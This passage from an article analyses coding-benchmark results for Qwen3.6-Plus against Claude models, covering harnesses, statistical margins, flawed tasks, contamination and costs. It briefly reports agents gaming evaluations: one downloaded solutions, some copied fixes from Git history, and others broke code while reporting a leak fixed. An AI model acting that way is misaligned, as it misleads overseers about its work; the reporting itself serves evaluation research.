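Alibaba's launch charts show Qwen3.6-Plus slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5 at fixing bugs and slightly ahead of it at command-line work. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were probably not tested under the same conditions on every benchmark. The scores are better evidence that Qwen3.6-Plus improved on its predecessor.

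### What Alibaba reported

Alibaba Cloud published the results as images, so websites that quote them often rely on someone having copied the numbers correctly. ToolHalla's *Qwen 3.6 Plus Review* (2026) gives six of the coding scores, and *Qwen3.6-Plus Benchmark*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, gives the same figures for the four main tests. The two comparison models' scores also appear as text in Hugging Face's copy of the later Qwen3.6-27B model card.

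| Test | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.8 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (Alibaba's corrected version) | 56.6 | 57.1 | 50.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.8 | 77.5 | 69.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.6 | 59.3 | 52.5 |
| NL2Repo | 37.9 | 43.2 | 32.2 |
| Claw-Eval (solved in all three attempts) | 58.7 | 59.6 | 48.1 |

ToolHalla and AI Productivity wrongly credit Google's Gemini 3 Pro with the 77.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and ToolHalla also credits it with the 43.2 on NL2Repo. The model card lists both scores under Claude Opus 4.5. ToolHalla's conclusion that Gemini leads for projects in several programming languages therefore seems to rest on a misread chart.

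### The three SWE-bench tests

A SWE-bench task starts from a bug report or feature request that a project's developers have already dealt with. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write the change. The grading program then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the second passes on the old code and should still pass. In the voucher example, `test_voucher_counts_once` would belong to the first group and the older test of the cart page to the second. The agent does not see the tests and gets credit only if they all pass.

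The three versions draw on different projects:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI selected them in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark.
- SWE-bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.
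- SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, none of them Python.

Alibaba ran these tests in its own unpublished harness, which gives the model a command line and a tool for editing files. An outside team can build a similar harness but cannot repeat the exact test. The harness studies discussed earlier found that a different harness can change a score by several points.

It is also unclear whether Claude was tested with the same harness. Its scores of 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified and 59.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are those Anthropic published when it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Alibaba probably copied them, in which case each company tested its own model in its own way. This is common and tends to show every model at its best, but it makes a two-point gap hard to interpret.

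Alibaba says it corrected some problematic tasks in SWE-bench Pro and ran all the models on the corrected set. That makes the comparison within Alibaba's table fairer, but the 56.6 isn't comparable with SWE-bench Pro scores published elsewhere. Anthropic's own figure for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 is 53.4, lower than the 57.1 Alibaba measured for Opus 4.5. The newer model is unlikely to be worse, so the corrections or the harness probably raised the scores in Alibaba's table. The launch notes do not list the corrected tasks.

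### Terminal-Bench and its time limit

In Terminal-Bench, an agent works at a command line in a container, a closed-off copy of a computer system. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each task to a timed exam. A task consists of a written instruction, the container with its files, a known correct solution, a set of tests, and limits on time, processors and memory. The tests run after the agent stops. In one task, `query-optimize`, the agent has to write a faster version of a database query.

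Alibaba used the benchmark's standard harness, Terminus-2, and averaged five runs, which is good practice. But it gave the model three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory per task. Alibaba doesn't say in its notes whether Claude had the same time and hardware, and if it copied Claude's score of 59.3 from elsewhere, it had no control over those conditions.

The organizers of Terminal-Bench do not accept changed time limits on their leaderboard. Their *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why they removed the score of an agent whose developer had allowed 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks in the version then in use had a five-minute limit. An agent with more time may do better. The developer resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place, so a longer limit doesn't always explain a good score.

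The time limit often matters, though. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on a later version of the benchmark ran out of time. When they extended the limit, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared. Hardware also affects scores. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. Scores under the most and least generous settings differed by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, but beyond that it helped the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

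Qwen3.6-Plus may benefit more than most models from a long time limit. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 36 seconds before the model began its answer, compared with a median of 12 seconds for models at similar prices. If each step of a 40-step job took 24 seconds longer, the job would take an extra 16 minutes. That would matter little with a three-hour limit but could make the model run out of time with a short one. The real delay could be smaller, because steps in an agent's loop may need less reasoning than the questions Artificial Analysis used.

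The tasks have also changed. In May 2026, a month after the launch, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. In `query-optimize`, the instructions had called for one dialect of the query language SQL, but the tests required another. Nine tasks had broken because outside software or websites they relied on had changed since the benchmark came out. A model tested in November 2025 and one tested in spring 2026 may therefore have faced slightly different versions of those nine tasks, and Qwen3.6-Plus leads Opus 4.5 by only two tasks.

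Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 percent. Scores from the two versions should not be compared with each other.

### NL2Repo, SkillsBench and the two Claw tests

In NL2Repo, an agent starts with a written specification and an empty folder and must write a complete Python library. The grading program runs the original library's tests on the result. The task is closer to starting a new project than to fixing a bug. Qwen3.6-Plus trailed Opus 4.5 the most on this benchmark, by 5.3 points. Alibaba took the Claude score from the benchmark's public leaderboard and ran the other models itself, in Claude Code with up to 900 turns. Part of the gap could come from that difference in set-up, though the direction of the effect is unknown.

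SkillsBench tests how well an agent uses "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. The comparison at launch was also uneven, because the Claude score came from the leaderboard and covered 87 tasks, while Alibaba ran the other models on 78, leaving out tasks that depend on outside services.

The later model card gives Opus 4.5 a score of 45.3 and no longer mentions the leaderboard. If that is still the leaderboard figure, Claude solved about 39 of 87 tasks. Alibaba dropped nine tasks, and Claude might have solved all or none of them:

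(39.4 − 9) / 78 = 39%

39.4 / 78 = 51%

On the 78 tasks that Alibaba used, Claude's score could thus be anywhere from 39 to 51 percent. A Qwen score within that range would not show which model is better. The comparison among Qwen models is more reliable. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* reports that the larger model scored 9.9 points higher than Qwen3.6-Plus on SkillsBench and 5.0 points higher on NL2Repo.

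Claw-Eval consists of jobs with many steps for assistants such as OpenClaw. The published score of 58.7 is easy to misread, because it matches the stricter of the benchmark's two measures, called Pass^3. A task counts only if the agent solves it in all three attempts, whereas the similar-looking pass@3 requires just one success. Suppose an agent had an 84 percent chance of success at every attempt:

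Pass^3 = 0.84³ = 59%

pass@3 = 1 − 0.16³ = 99.6%

Pass^3 is more useful than the average score for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 59.6 on Pass^3 but averages 76.6 on the same tasks, so a reader who mistakenly compares its average with Qwen3.6-Plus's Pass^3 could conclude that Qwen3.6-Plus is far behind.

QwenClawBench is Alibaba's own test of the same kind of assistant, based on what its users ask for. The public version on Qwen's leaderboard has 100 tasks in eight areas of work. A program checks some results, a Claude model grades others, and some tasks combine the two. In the combined tasks, the agent gets nothing for the Claude model's grade unless it scores at least 75 percent on the automatic checks. With the weights in Qwen's example, 60 percent for the checks and 40 for the grade, an agent with 75 on the checks and 95 from the grader would receive:

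0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 95 = 83

A score of 74 on the checks would give only 0.6 × 74 = 44.4 for the task, so small differences in an agent's work can produce large differences in its task score. Overall scores on QwenClawBench, however, are close. In the later model card, Opus 4.5 scored 52.3 and the four Qwen models scored between 51.8 and 53.4, so the benchmark is of little help in choosing among them, even though they differ widely on other tests.

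### How much is chance

A benchmark is a sample of all the tasks that someone might give a model. With different tasks of the same kind, the score would come out a little differently. For a score of 78.8 percent on 500 tasks, the standard error is:

√(0.788 × 0.212 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 3.6 points, so the data fit a true success rate anywhere between roughly 75 and 82 percent. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

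| Test | Tasks | Margin for Qwen3.6-Plus | Compared with Opus 4.5 | Compared with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±3.6 | −2.1 (10 or 11 tasks) | +2.6 (13 tasks) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | ±3.6 | −0.5 (4 tasks) | +5.7 (42 tasks) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | ±5.0 | −3.7 (11 tasks) | +4.5 (13 or 14 tasks) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | ±10.1 | +2.3 (2 tasks) | +9.1 (8 tasks) |

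The row for SWE-bench Pro assumes that Alibaba kept all 731 public tasks. The margin for Terminal-Bench should be somewhat smaller than shown because averaging five runs reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 89 tasks.

Qwen3.6-Plus leads Claude by two tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench, though ToolHalla calls the result "genuinely significant" and put "Beats Claude on Coding" in its headline.

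These margins are a little too wide for comparing two models, since both models attempted the same tasks. The margin on the gap between them depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If there were 60 such tasks for Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, the margin would be about 1.96 × √60 = 15 tasks, and a gap of 10 tasks could easily be chance. If there were only 20, the margin would be about 9 tasks, and the same gap would probably be real. Alibaba's launch notes contain no results for individual tasks, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

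Scores also change when the same model repeats the same tasks. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most likely token each time. Alibaba used a temperature of 1.0, which allows more variety. It says it averaged five runs on Terminal-Bench, but doesn't say how many it used for the SWE-bench tests. If each score comes from a single run, the 2.1-point gap between Qwen3.6-Plus and Opus 4.5 is about the size of the smallest variation in that study.

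The improvement over Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is more convincing. Alibaba ran both models, and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 2.6 to 10.6 points higher on each of the six tests in the company's table. The smallest of these gains could be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain higher scores on all six tests.

In Alibaba's results, the small open-weight Qwen3.6-27B scores close to Qwen3.6-Plus. It trails by 1.6 to 3.1 points on the three SWE-bench tests and Terminal-Bench and by 1.7 on NL2Repo, but leads by 1.9 on Claw-Eval. A team that cannot send its code to Alibaba may therefore lose less by using the smaller model than the difference in size suggests, though the benchmarks may miss differences that appear in longer or more unusual work.

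### Flawed tasks and leaked answers

On 23 February 2026, more than five weeks before Qwen3.6-Plus launched, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026): many of the remaining tasks are faulty, and models have seen some of the answers.

The company had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, is to add support for a Python feature. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the request, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests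 checked for features that weren't in the request.

If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. Qwen3.6-Plus solved about 394 and Opus 4.5 about 404, so both would be close to the limit and the test would be of little use for comparing them. The limit isn't strict, though, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI suspects it did so partly from memory.

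SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, whose code, discussions and eventual fixes are likely to be in a model's training data. Benchmark specialists call this contamination. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of other fixes.

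OpenAI did not test a Qwen model, but Qwen3.6-Plus was probably trained on some of these projects too. If so, 78.8 percent would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar code. The effect of contamination on the comparison with Opus 4.5 is less clear, since either model might have memorized more of the answers. A team can avoid the problem by testing with bugs from its own private repository.

There is some reason to be cautious about OpenAI's motives for dropping the benchmark, since it sells competing models and the best published score at the time was 80.9, from Anthropic's Opus 4.5. But OpenAI published the names of the example tasks and the models' replies, so anyone can compare the replies with the original fixes. Its own GPT-5.2 was also among the models that had memorized answers.

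OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer signs of contamination in it, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The company's AI-assisted review identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and its human reviewers identified 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit by an independent researcher, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

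Some of the faults can raise scores. OpenAI's human reviewers found that 9.4 percent of the benchmark had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's Git history, which records past changes.

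These audits support Alibaba's decision to correct the benchmark, which it made before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. But without a list of the corrections, readers can't tell how many of the broken tasks Alibaba caught. Alibaba also doesn't say in its notes whether it removed the later history from the repositories.

Terminal-Bench has a similar problem, because its solutions are public and agents can use the internet during a task. In the *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, Terminal-Bench's organizers announced that they would have an AI judge inspect every successful attempt on the leaderboard. They found that one agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded the solution in several attempts, and they changed those results to zero. Nothing suggests that Qwen3.6-Plus did this, but Alibaba's notes don't mention checking for it.

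### Why Alibaba compared the model with Opus 4.5

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two months before Alibaba published its charts, which used an older Claude model. On the day Qwen3.6-Plus launched, a Hacker News commenter called the use of the older model "clearly an attempt to deceive". The commenter argued that the charts showed the Claude logo and that readers had to check the small print to see which version was used.

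Others in the discussion defended Alibaba. One said that Opus 4.6 was too recent for Alibaba to have built Qwen3.6-Plus to compete with it, and that it was normal for a company to show which model it had caught up with. Another thought Opus 4.5 was the better model in practice. iWeaver, an AI software company, says the Plus series isn't Alibaba's top tier, so comparing it with the newest flagships would be inappropriate.

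None of these replies is very persuasive. Adding a column to a chart takes no development time, and Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.6 were already public. The argument about product tiers would justify choosing one of Anthropic's cheaper models, but Alibaba chose the previous version of Anthropic's most expensive line.

The effect of comparing Qwen3.6-Plus with Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8, practically the same as Opus 4.5, so using it would not have changed that comparison. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the only one of the four main tests on which Qwen3.6-Plus beat Claude. It led Opus 4.5 by 2.3 points, but would have trailed Opus 4.6, which scored 65.4, by 3.8. Alibaba labeled the older model correctly, so "deceive" may be too strong, but the choice made Qwen3.6-Plus look more competitive than it was in April 2026. Later that month,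 Alibaba's larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen3.6-Plus on Terminal-Bench 2.0, level with Opus 4.6.

### Scores from outside Alibaba

Independent results for Qwen3.6-Plus are harder to find than Alibaba's, and some that look independent aren't. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.6 Plus* (2026) lists 78.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified in a table it credits to Artificial Analysis, but the score is identical to Alibaba's and is probably a copy of it.

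The table's other coding figures, as of 8 April 2026, appear to be Artificial Analysis's own measurements. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 43.9 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult command-line tasks, and 40.7 percent on SciCode, which asks for programs that solve scientific problems. Its overall Coding Index was 42.9. The table has obvious typing errors, including a score of 882 percent on a science test, so it needs careful reading. Alibaba's higher score of 61.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is consistent with the 43.9 percent, because Terminal-Bench Hard uses different, harder tasks. The lower score does suggest that the model will fail more often than it succeeds on difficult command-line work.

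A direct comparison with Opus 4.6 comes from PawBench, a set of 150 agent tasks published by AgentScope. This is an open-source project that started at Alibaba, so the test isn't fully independent, and it covers more than coding. It ran each model in three harnesses:

| Harness | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 71.4 | 78.4 | 7.0 |
| OpenClaw | 73.6 | 76.1 | 2.5 |
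| QwenPaw | 76.5 | 78.3 | 1.8 |
| Average | 73.8 | 77.6 | 3.8 |

Claude leads in all three harnesses, but the gap is almost four times as wide in Hermes as in QwenPaw, AgentScope's own harness. Because the harness can affect the score, Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* reports scores for each combination of model and harness, which would be sensible for any coding benchmark.

A programmer in the Hacker News discussion reported that, contrary to Alibaba's charts, Qwen3.6-Plus did noticeably worse than Qwen3.5-Plus in the same coding harness. It also got stuck in long loops of reasoning. One person's tests on launch day can't outweigh hundreds of benchmark tasks, but a model can improve on average and still do worse on a particular kind of work.

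### How far the top scores have moved

The April charts no longer show how Qwen3.6-Plus compares with the best models. According to OpenAI, the top score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months. Alibaba reported 56.6 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Alibaba's corrections prevent an exact comparison, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 24 points.

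Terminal-Bench also has newer versions. By the time version 3.0 came out in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 83.8 percent on version 2.1, and the organizers considered many of that version's tasks too easy to separate the leading models. The best models scored only about 34 percent on the harder tasks of version 3.0. Version 4.0 then adjusted the time and hardware limits so that fewer attempts would fail for lack of either. In a late 2026 ranking for version 4.1 on the website of Snorkel AI, a company that contributed tasks to the benchmark, an agent called Copilot Fusion is first with 71.2 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 65.8 percent each. These scores come from a much harder set of tasks than the 61.6 of Qwen3.6-Plus, so the similar numbers don't indicate similar performance.

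## Comparing Qwen3.6-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the middle of Anthropic's three model sizes, came out on 17 February 2026, about six weeks before Qwen3.6-Plus. In the one study that clearly tested both under the same conditions, the two models completed almost the same number of tasks. Sonnet costs about nine times as much per token.

### The published scores

Alibaba does not seem to have compared the two models itself. Alibaba Cloud's launch notes mention Claude Opus 4.5 but not Sonnet 4.6, and the blog post *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus* (2026) lists the rivals as Opus 4.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM5. Third parties have compared the models using the two companies' figures. For example, LLM Stats' *Claude Sonnet 4.6 vs Qwen3.6 Plus* (17 April 2026) puts Qwen3.6-Plus ahead on five of seven benchmarks.

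The Sonnet scores below match the system card that Anthropic published for the model.

| Test | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.8 | 79.6 | Sonnet by 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.8 | 75.9 | Sonnet by 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.6 | 59.1 | Qwen by 2.5 |
| MCP-Atlas | 74.1 | 61.3 | Qwen by 12.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 78.8 | 75.6 | Qwen by 3.2 |

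MCP-Atlas tests whether a model can find and combine outside tools, such as search engines and databases. MMMU-Pro consists of university-level questions about images, so it doesn't measure how well a model turns a screenshot into code.

Tables like this can mix different versions of a test. LLM Stats lists Sonnet at 49.0 and Qwen3.6-Plus at 28.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Sonnet scored 49.0 with tools such as web search, but 33.2 without them. The Qwen3.6-Plus score is probably without tools, since Alibaba treats the version with tools as a separate test. If so, the gap without tools is about 4 points, rather than the 20 in the table.

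### Why these scores don't settle the question

Sonnet leads Qwen3.6-Plus on SWE-bench Verified by four tasks out of 500. Anthropic raised Sonnet's score from 79.6 to 80.2, or three tasks, just by adding a few sentences to the prompt. It told the model to use its tools more than 100 times if possible, write its own tests first and look for the root cause. Alibaba used its own harness, and Sonnet's score in that harness is unknown.

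Outside measurements can even reverse the order. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists the model at 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified, well below Anthropic's figure. Compared with that score, Alibaba's 78.8 percent makes Qwen3.6-Plus look clearly better. A different harness or prompt can produce a gap as large as the one between Epoch AI's and Anthropic's figures, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic inflated its score.

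On Terminal-Bench 2.0, both companies used the Terminus-2 harness and ran the 89 tasks five times, so the scores are more comparable. Qwen3.6-Plus leads by about two tasks. But Anthropic kept the benchmark's normal time limits, while Alibaba allowed three hours per task. Anthropic also notes beside its chart that Sonnet ran with no thinking, so it had no separate reasoning phase. Both differences probably favoured Qwen3.6-Plus.

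The large gap on MCP-Atlas mostly disappears with Sonnet 4.6's updated scores. In April 2026, Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, upgraded the model that grades the answers, added retries for temporary tool failures, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. It then rescored the models on its leaderboard. Sonnet 4.6 now scores 69.5 percent on all 1,000 tasks and 72.8 percent on the 500 public ones.

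Alibaba used only the public tasks, so 72.8 is the better figure to compare with its 74.1. The gap is 1.3 points, or six or seven of the 500 tasks, and the margin of error on a single score of this kind is about 4 points. Alibaba does not say in its notes which turn limit it used, so even the new figures may not be fully comparable. Scale AI doesn't list Qwen3.6-Plus.

Sonnet's 75.6 on MMMU-Pro is its score with tools, and it scored 74.5 without them. Alibaba's launch notes don't mention tools for this test, so Qwen3.6-Plus leads by 3.2 or 4.3 points, depending on which Sonnet score is used. Qwen3.6-Plus may well be somewhat better at understanding images, but this is weak evidence about frontend work. No published test seems to compare the two models on turning designs into code.

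### RealClawBench: both models under the same conditions

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li et al., 2026) tested 14 models, including Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 281 tasks in OpenClaw. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with Alibaba or Anthropic.

The tasks come from requests that one organization's employees made to OpenClaw during their ordinary work. The team started with 76,155 sessions in which the agent had tools available. It removed automatic messages, unclear requests and jobs whose results a program could not check. For each remaining task, it rebuilt the files the agent would need, rewrote the request to make sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. It removed or replaced private information.

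In one task, the agent had to fix a security leak in login code for Lark, an office messaging app. An error message could reveal users' access tokens, which work like temporary passwords. The agent had to pass the message through an existing cleaning function, leave the rest of the login code intact and print a confirmation. Among the runs the team examined, 18 passed and 26 failed. Some failed runs fixed the leak but left out the confirmation. In more serious failures, the agent deleted important functions while rewriting the file and then reported that the leak was fixed.

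Every model had the same tools for reading, editing and searching files and running commands. It had 600 seconds per task and attempted each task three times. The first six rows of this table average the three attempts:

| | Tasks | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File creation | 57 | 61.4% | 56.1% |
| Code fixing | 63 | 47.6% | 49.7% |
| Questions about data or code | 88 | 56.4% | 59.1% |
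| Command execution | 24 | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Project building | 49 | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| All tasks | 281 | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) | 281 | 67.6% | 70.5% |

The overall gap of half a point is about 1.4 of the 281 tasks. Even if the two models disagreed on only 28 tasks, the margin of error on the gap for a single attempt would be about 10 tasks. Averaging three attempts narrows the margin somewhat, but not nearly enough to make a gap of 1.4 tasks meaningful.

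The results for each type of work are no more conclusive. Qwen3.6-Plus leads in file creation by three tasks and in project building by fewer than two. Sonnet leads in answering questions about data or code by a little over two tasks and in code fixing by about one, which is too small a lead to be a reason for a team that mostly fixes bugs to choose it.

The pass@3 scores are more interesting. Sonnet solved about 198 tasks at least once and Qwen3.6-Plus about 190, although their averages were nearly equal. Sonnet must therefore have been less consistent. On the tasks that each model solved at least once, its average number of successes in three attempts was:

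Qwen3.6-Plus: 3 × 55.8 / 67.6 = 2.5

Sonnet 4.6: 3 × 55.3 / 70.5 = 2.4

If this small difference is real, Sonnet would gain more from repeated attempts, provided the team's tests can identify the successful one. Qwen3.6-Plus would be slightly more dependable on a single attempt.

Lv and colleagues also built 34 tasks from later sessions. Sonnet scored 60.8 percent on these and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 54.9 percent, a gap of two tasks. Adding them to the original 281 tasks puts Sonnet ahead overall by less than one task, so the models' ranking depends on which set is used.

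#### What the benchmark leaves out

The researchers point out several limitations:

- The tasks reflect how one group of people used OpenClaw. Other developers may ask for different things.
- Jobs that depend on private services, passwords or a graphical interface were harder to rebuild, so the team more often removed or simplified them.
- The checking programs can miss poor design, security problems and code that will be hard to maintain. They also give no credit for useful partial work.
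- All results come from one harness and one time limit.

The time limit probably matters little. Lv and colleagues estimate that extending it from 600 to 900 seconds would raise the pass rate across all the models by only 0.4 points. They also removed tasks that required a judgment of taste, so the benchmark doesn't measure which model designs better-looking pages.

Results could differ on other agent tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus beat the larger Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.7 points on RealClawBench but trailed it by an average of 3.8 points on PawBench, the AgentScope benchmark described earlier. Both gaps may reflect the choice of tasks and harness more than the models' general ability.

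RealClawBench is good evidence that Qwen3.6-Plus and Sonnet 4.6 are close on this kind of work, but it can't rule out a difference of several points on a particular team's code. It is hard to find another study that tested both models.

### What users reported about Sonnet

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* includes some evidence on qualities that pass rates don't measure. In early tests comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, users preferred the newer model 59 percent of the time. They reported that it made fewer false claims of success, followed instructions better and was less likely to add unnecessary complexity. The announcement doesn't give the number of users, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in a good result. Alibaba has published no similar comparison for Qwen3.6-Plus.

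Sonnet's system card is a more substantial advantage. In it, Anthropic describes its safety tests and reports that Sonnet 4.6 resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages about as well as Opus 4.6. Buyers can at least examine these results, whereas Alibaba seems to have published nothing comparable.

Context length is unlikely to be a deciding factor between the two models. Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.6 with a one-million-token context window in beta, the same size as Qwen3.6-Plus's. Some comparison pages still list 200,000 tokens for Sonnet.

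### What the same session costs

Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens over a long session and writes 100,000. Anthropic set the launch price of Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With OpenRouter's price for Qwen3.6-Plus and no caching, the session costs:

Qwen3.6-Plus: 10 × $0.325 + 0.1 × $1.95 ≈ $3.45

Sonnet 4.6: 10 × $3 + 0.1 × $15 = $31.50

At Alibaba's own international price of $0.50 and $3.00, the Qwen session costs $5.30, still only about a sixth as much as Sonnet's.

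Caching lowers the cost of both models without changing the ratio between them much. AI Scroll's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Launches with Opus-Level Performance at Sonnet Pricing* lists cached Sonnet input at $0.30 per million tokens, 90% below the normal rate. Qwen3.6-Plus has the same percentage discount on OpenRouter. If 9 million of the 10 million input tokens came from the cache, the session would cost about $0.81 with Qwen3.6-Plus and $7.20 with Sonnet, before any charge for writing to the cache.

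Qwen's advantage shrinks when prompts are very long. If every prompt exceeded 256,000 tokens, Alibaba's higher rates would bring the session to about $20.60. AI Scroll also lists higher launch prices for Sonnet above 200,000 tokens, at $6 for input and $22.50 for output, which would bring the same session to $62.25. Anthropic may have changed this surcharge since launch, which a buyer can check in its *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective 31 August.

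These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which they probably won't. One model may need more steps, write longer reasoning or divide the same text into more tokens. But at OpenRouter's price, Qwen3.6-Plus would have to use about nine times as many tokens as Sonnet to cost the same.

Review time can matter more than the price difference. Sonnet's session costs $28 more, the price of 28 minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Qwen3.6-Plus loses its price advantage if its code takes half an hour longer to check and correct, and none of the benchmarks above measures that extra time.

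### How to run a trial

A team can get a more useful answer by testing both models on its own work:

1. Collect real tasks that the team has already finished, such as bug fixes and small features. For each one, restore the code from before the change and remove the later Git history. Keep the tests that check the result where the agent can't see them.
2. Give both models the same request, harness, tools, context limit and time limit. Use the same permission rules, since an agent that has to wait for approval may run out of time.
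3. Run each task three times with each model, starting from a fresh copy every time. Alternate between the models so that a slow day at one company doesn't affect all of its runs.
4. Run the hidden tests. Then have a developer review the changes that passed, without knowing which model wrote them, and decide whether to accept them.
5. Record the token bill and the minutes of human work for every run, including the failures.

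The reviewer should see the edits and test output as well as the agent's closing message. Lv and colleagues had a language model judge the results of all 281 tasks. Its verdicts matched people's 31.7 percent of the time when it saw only the request, the grading criteria and the final output, and 81.5 percent of the time when it also saw the tool records and the results of the checks.

#### Cost per accepted change

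The most useful single number is the total cost divided by the number of changes the team would actually merge:

cost per accepted change = (token bill + cost of human time) / accepted changes

Suppose each model makes one attempt at 50 tasks of the size described above, and every result takes 15 minutes to review at $60 an hour. The review then costs 50 × $15 = $750 per model. If the team accepts 28 changes from Qwen3.6-Plus and 30 from Sonnet, the figures are:

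Qwen3.6-Plus: ($172.50 + $750) / 28 = $33

Sonnet 4.6: ($1,575 + $750) / 30 = $78

Now suppose Qwen's changes take 45 minutes each to review and correct. Its cost per accepted change rises to ($172.50 + $2,250) / 28 = $87, and Sonnet becomes cheaper. These numbers are invented, but they show why a team should time its reviews.

#### How many tasks it takes

Small differences in success rate are very expensive to detect. As with the benchmark scores, the calculation depends on the tasks that only one model solves. Let *d* be the share of tasks that exactly one model solves, and *g* the gap in their success rates. The number of tasks needed is roughly:

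n = 7.84 × (d − g²) / g²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For models that disagree on 30 percent of the tasks and differ by 5 points:

n = 7.84 × (0.30 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 930

| True gap | Tasks needed if the models disagree on 30% |
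|---|---|
| 5 points | About 930 |
| 10 points | About 230 |
| 20 points | About 50 |

The token cost of 930 tasks is manageable. Attempting every task once would cost about $470 with Qwen3.6-Plus and $4,300 with Sonnet, assuming no caching and the token use that Hu and colleagues measured for Qwen3.6-Plus in OpenCode. Finding 930 suitable tasks and reviewing 1,860 results would be much harder. At 10 minutes each, the reviews alone would take 310 hours.

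Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but the team shouldn't count three runs of 50 tasks as 150 tasks.

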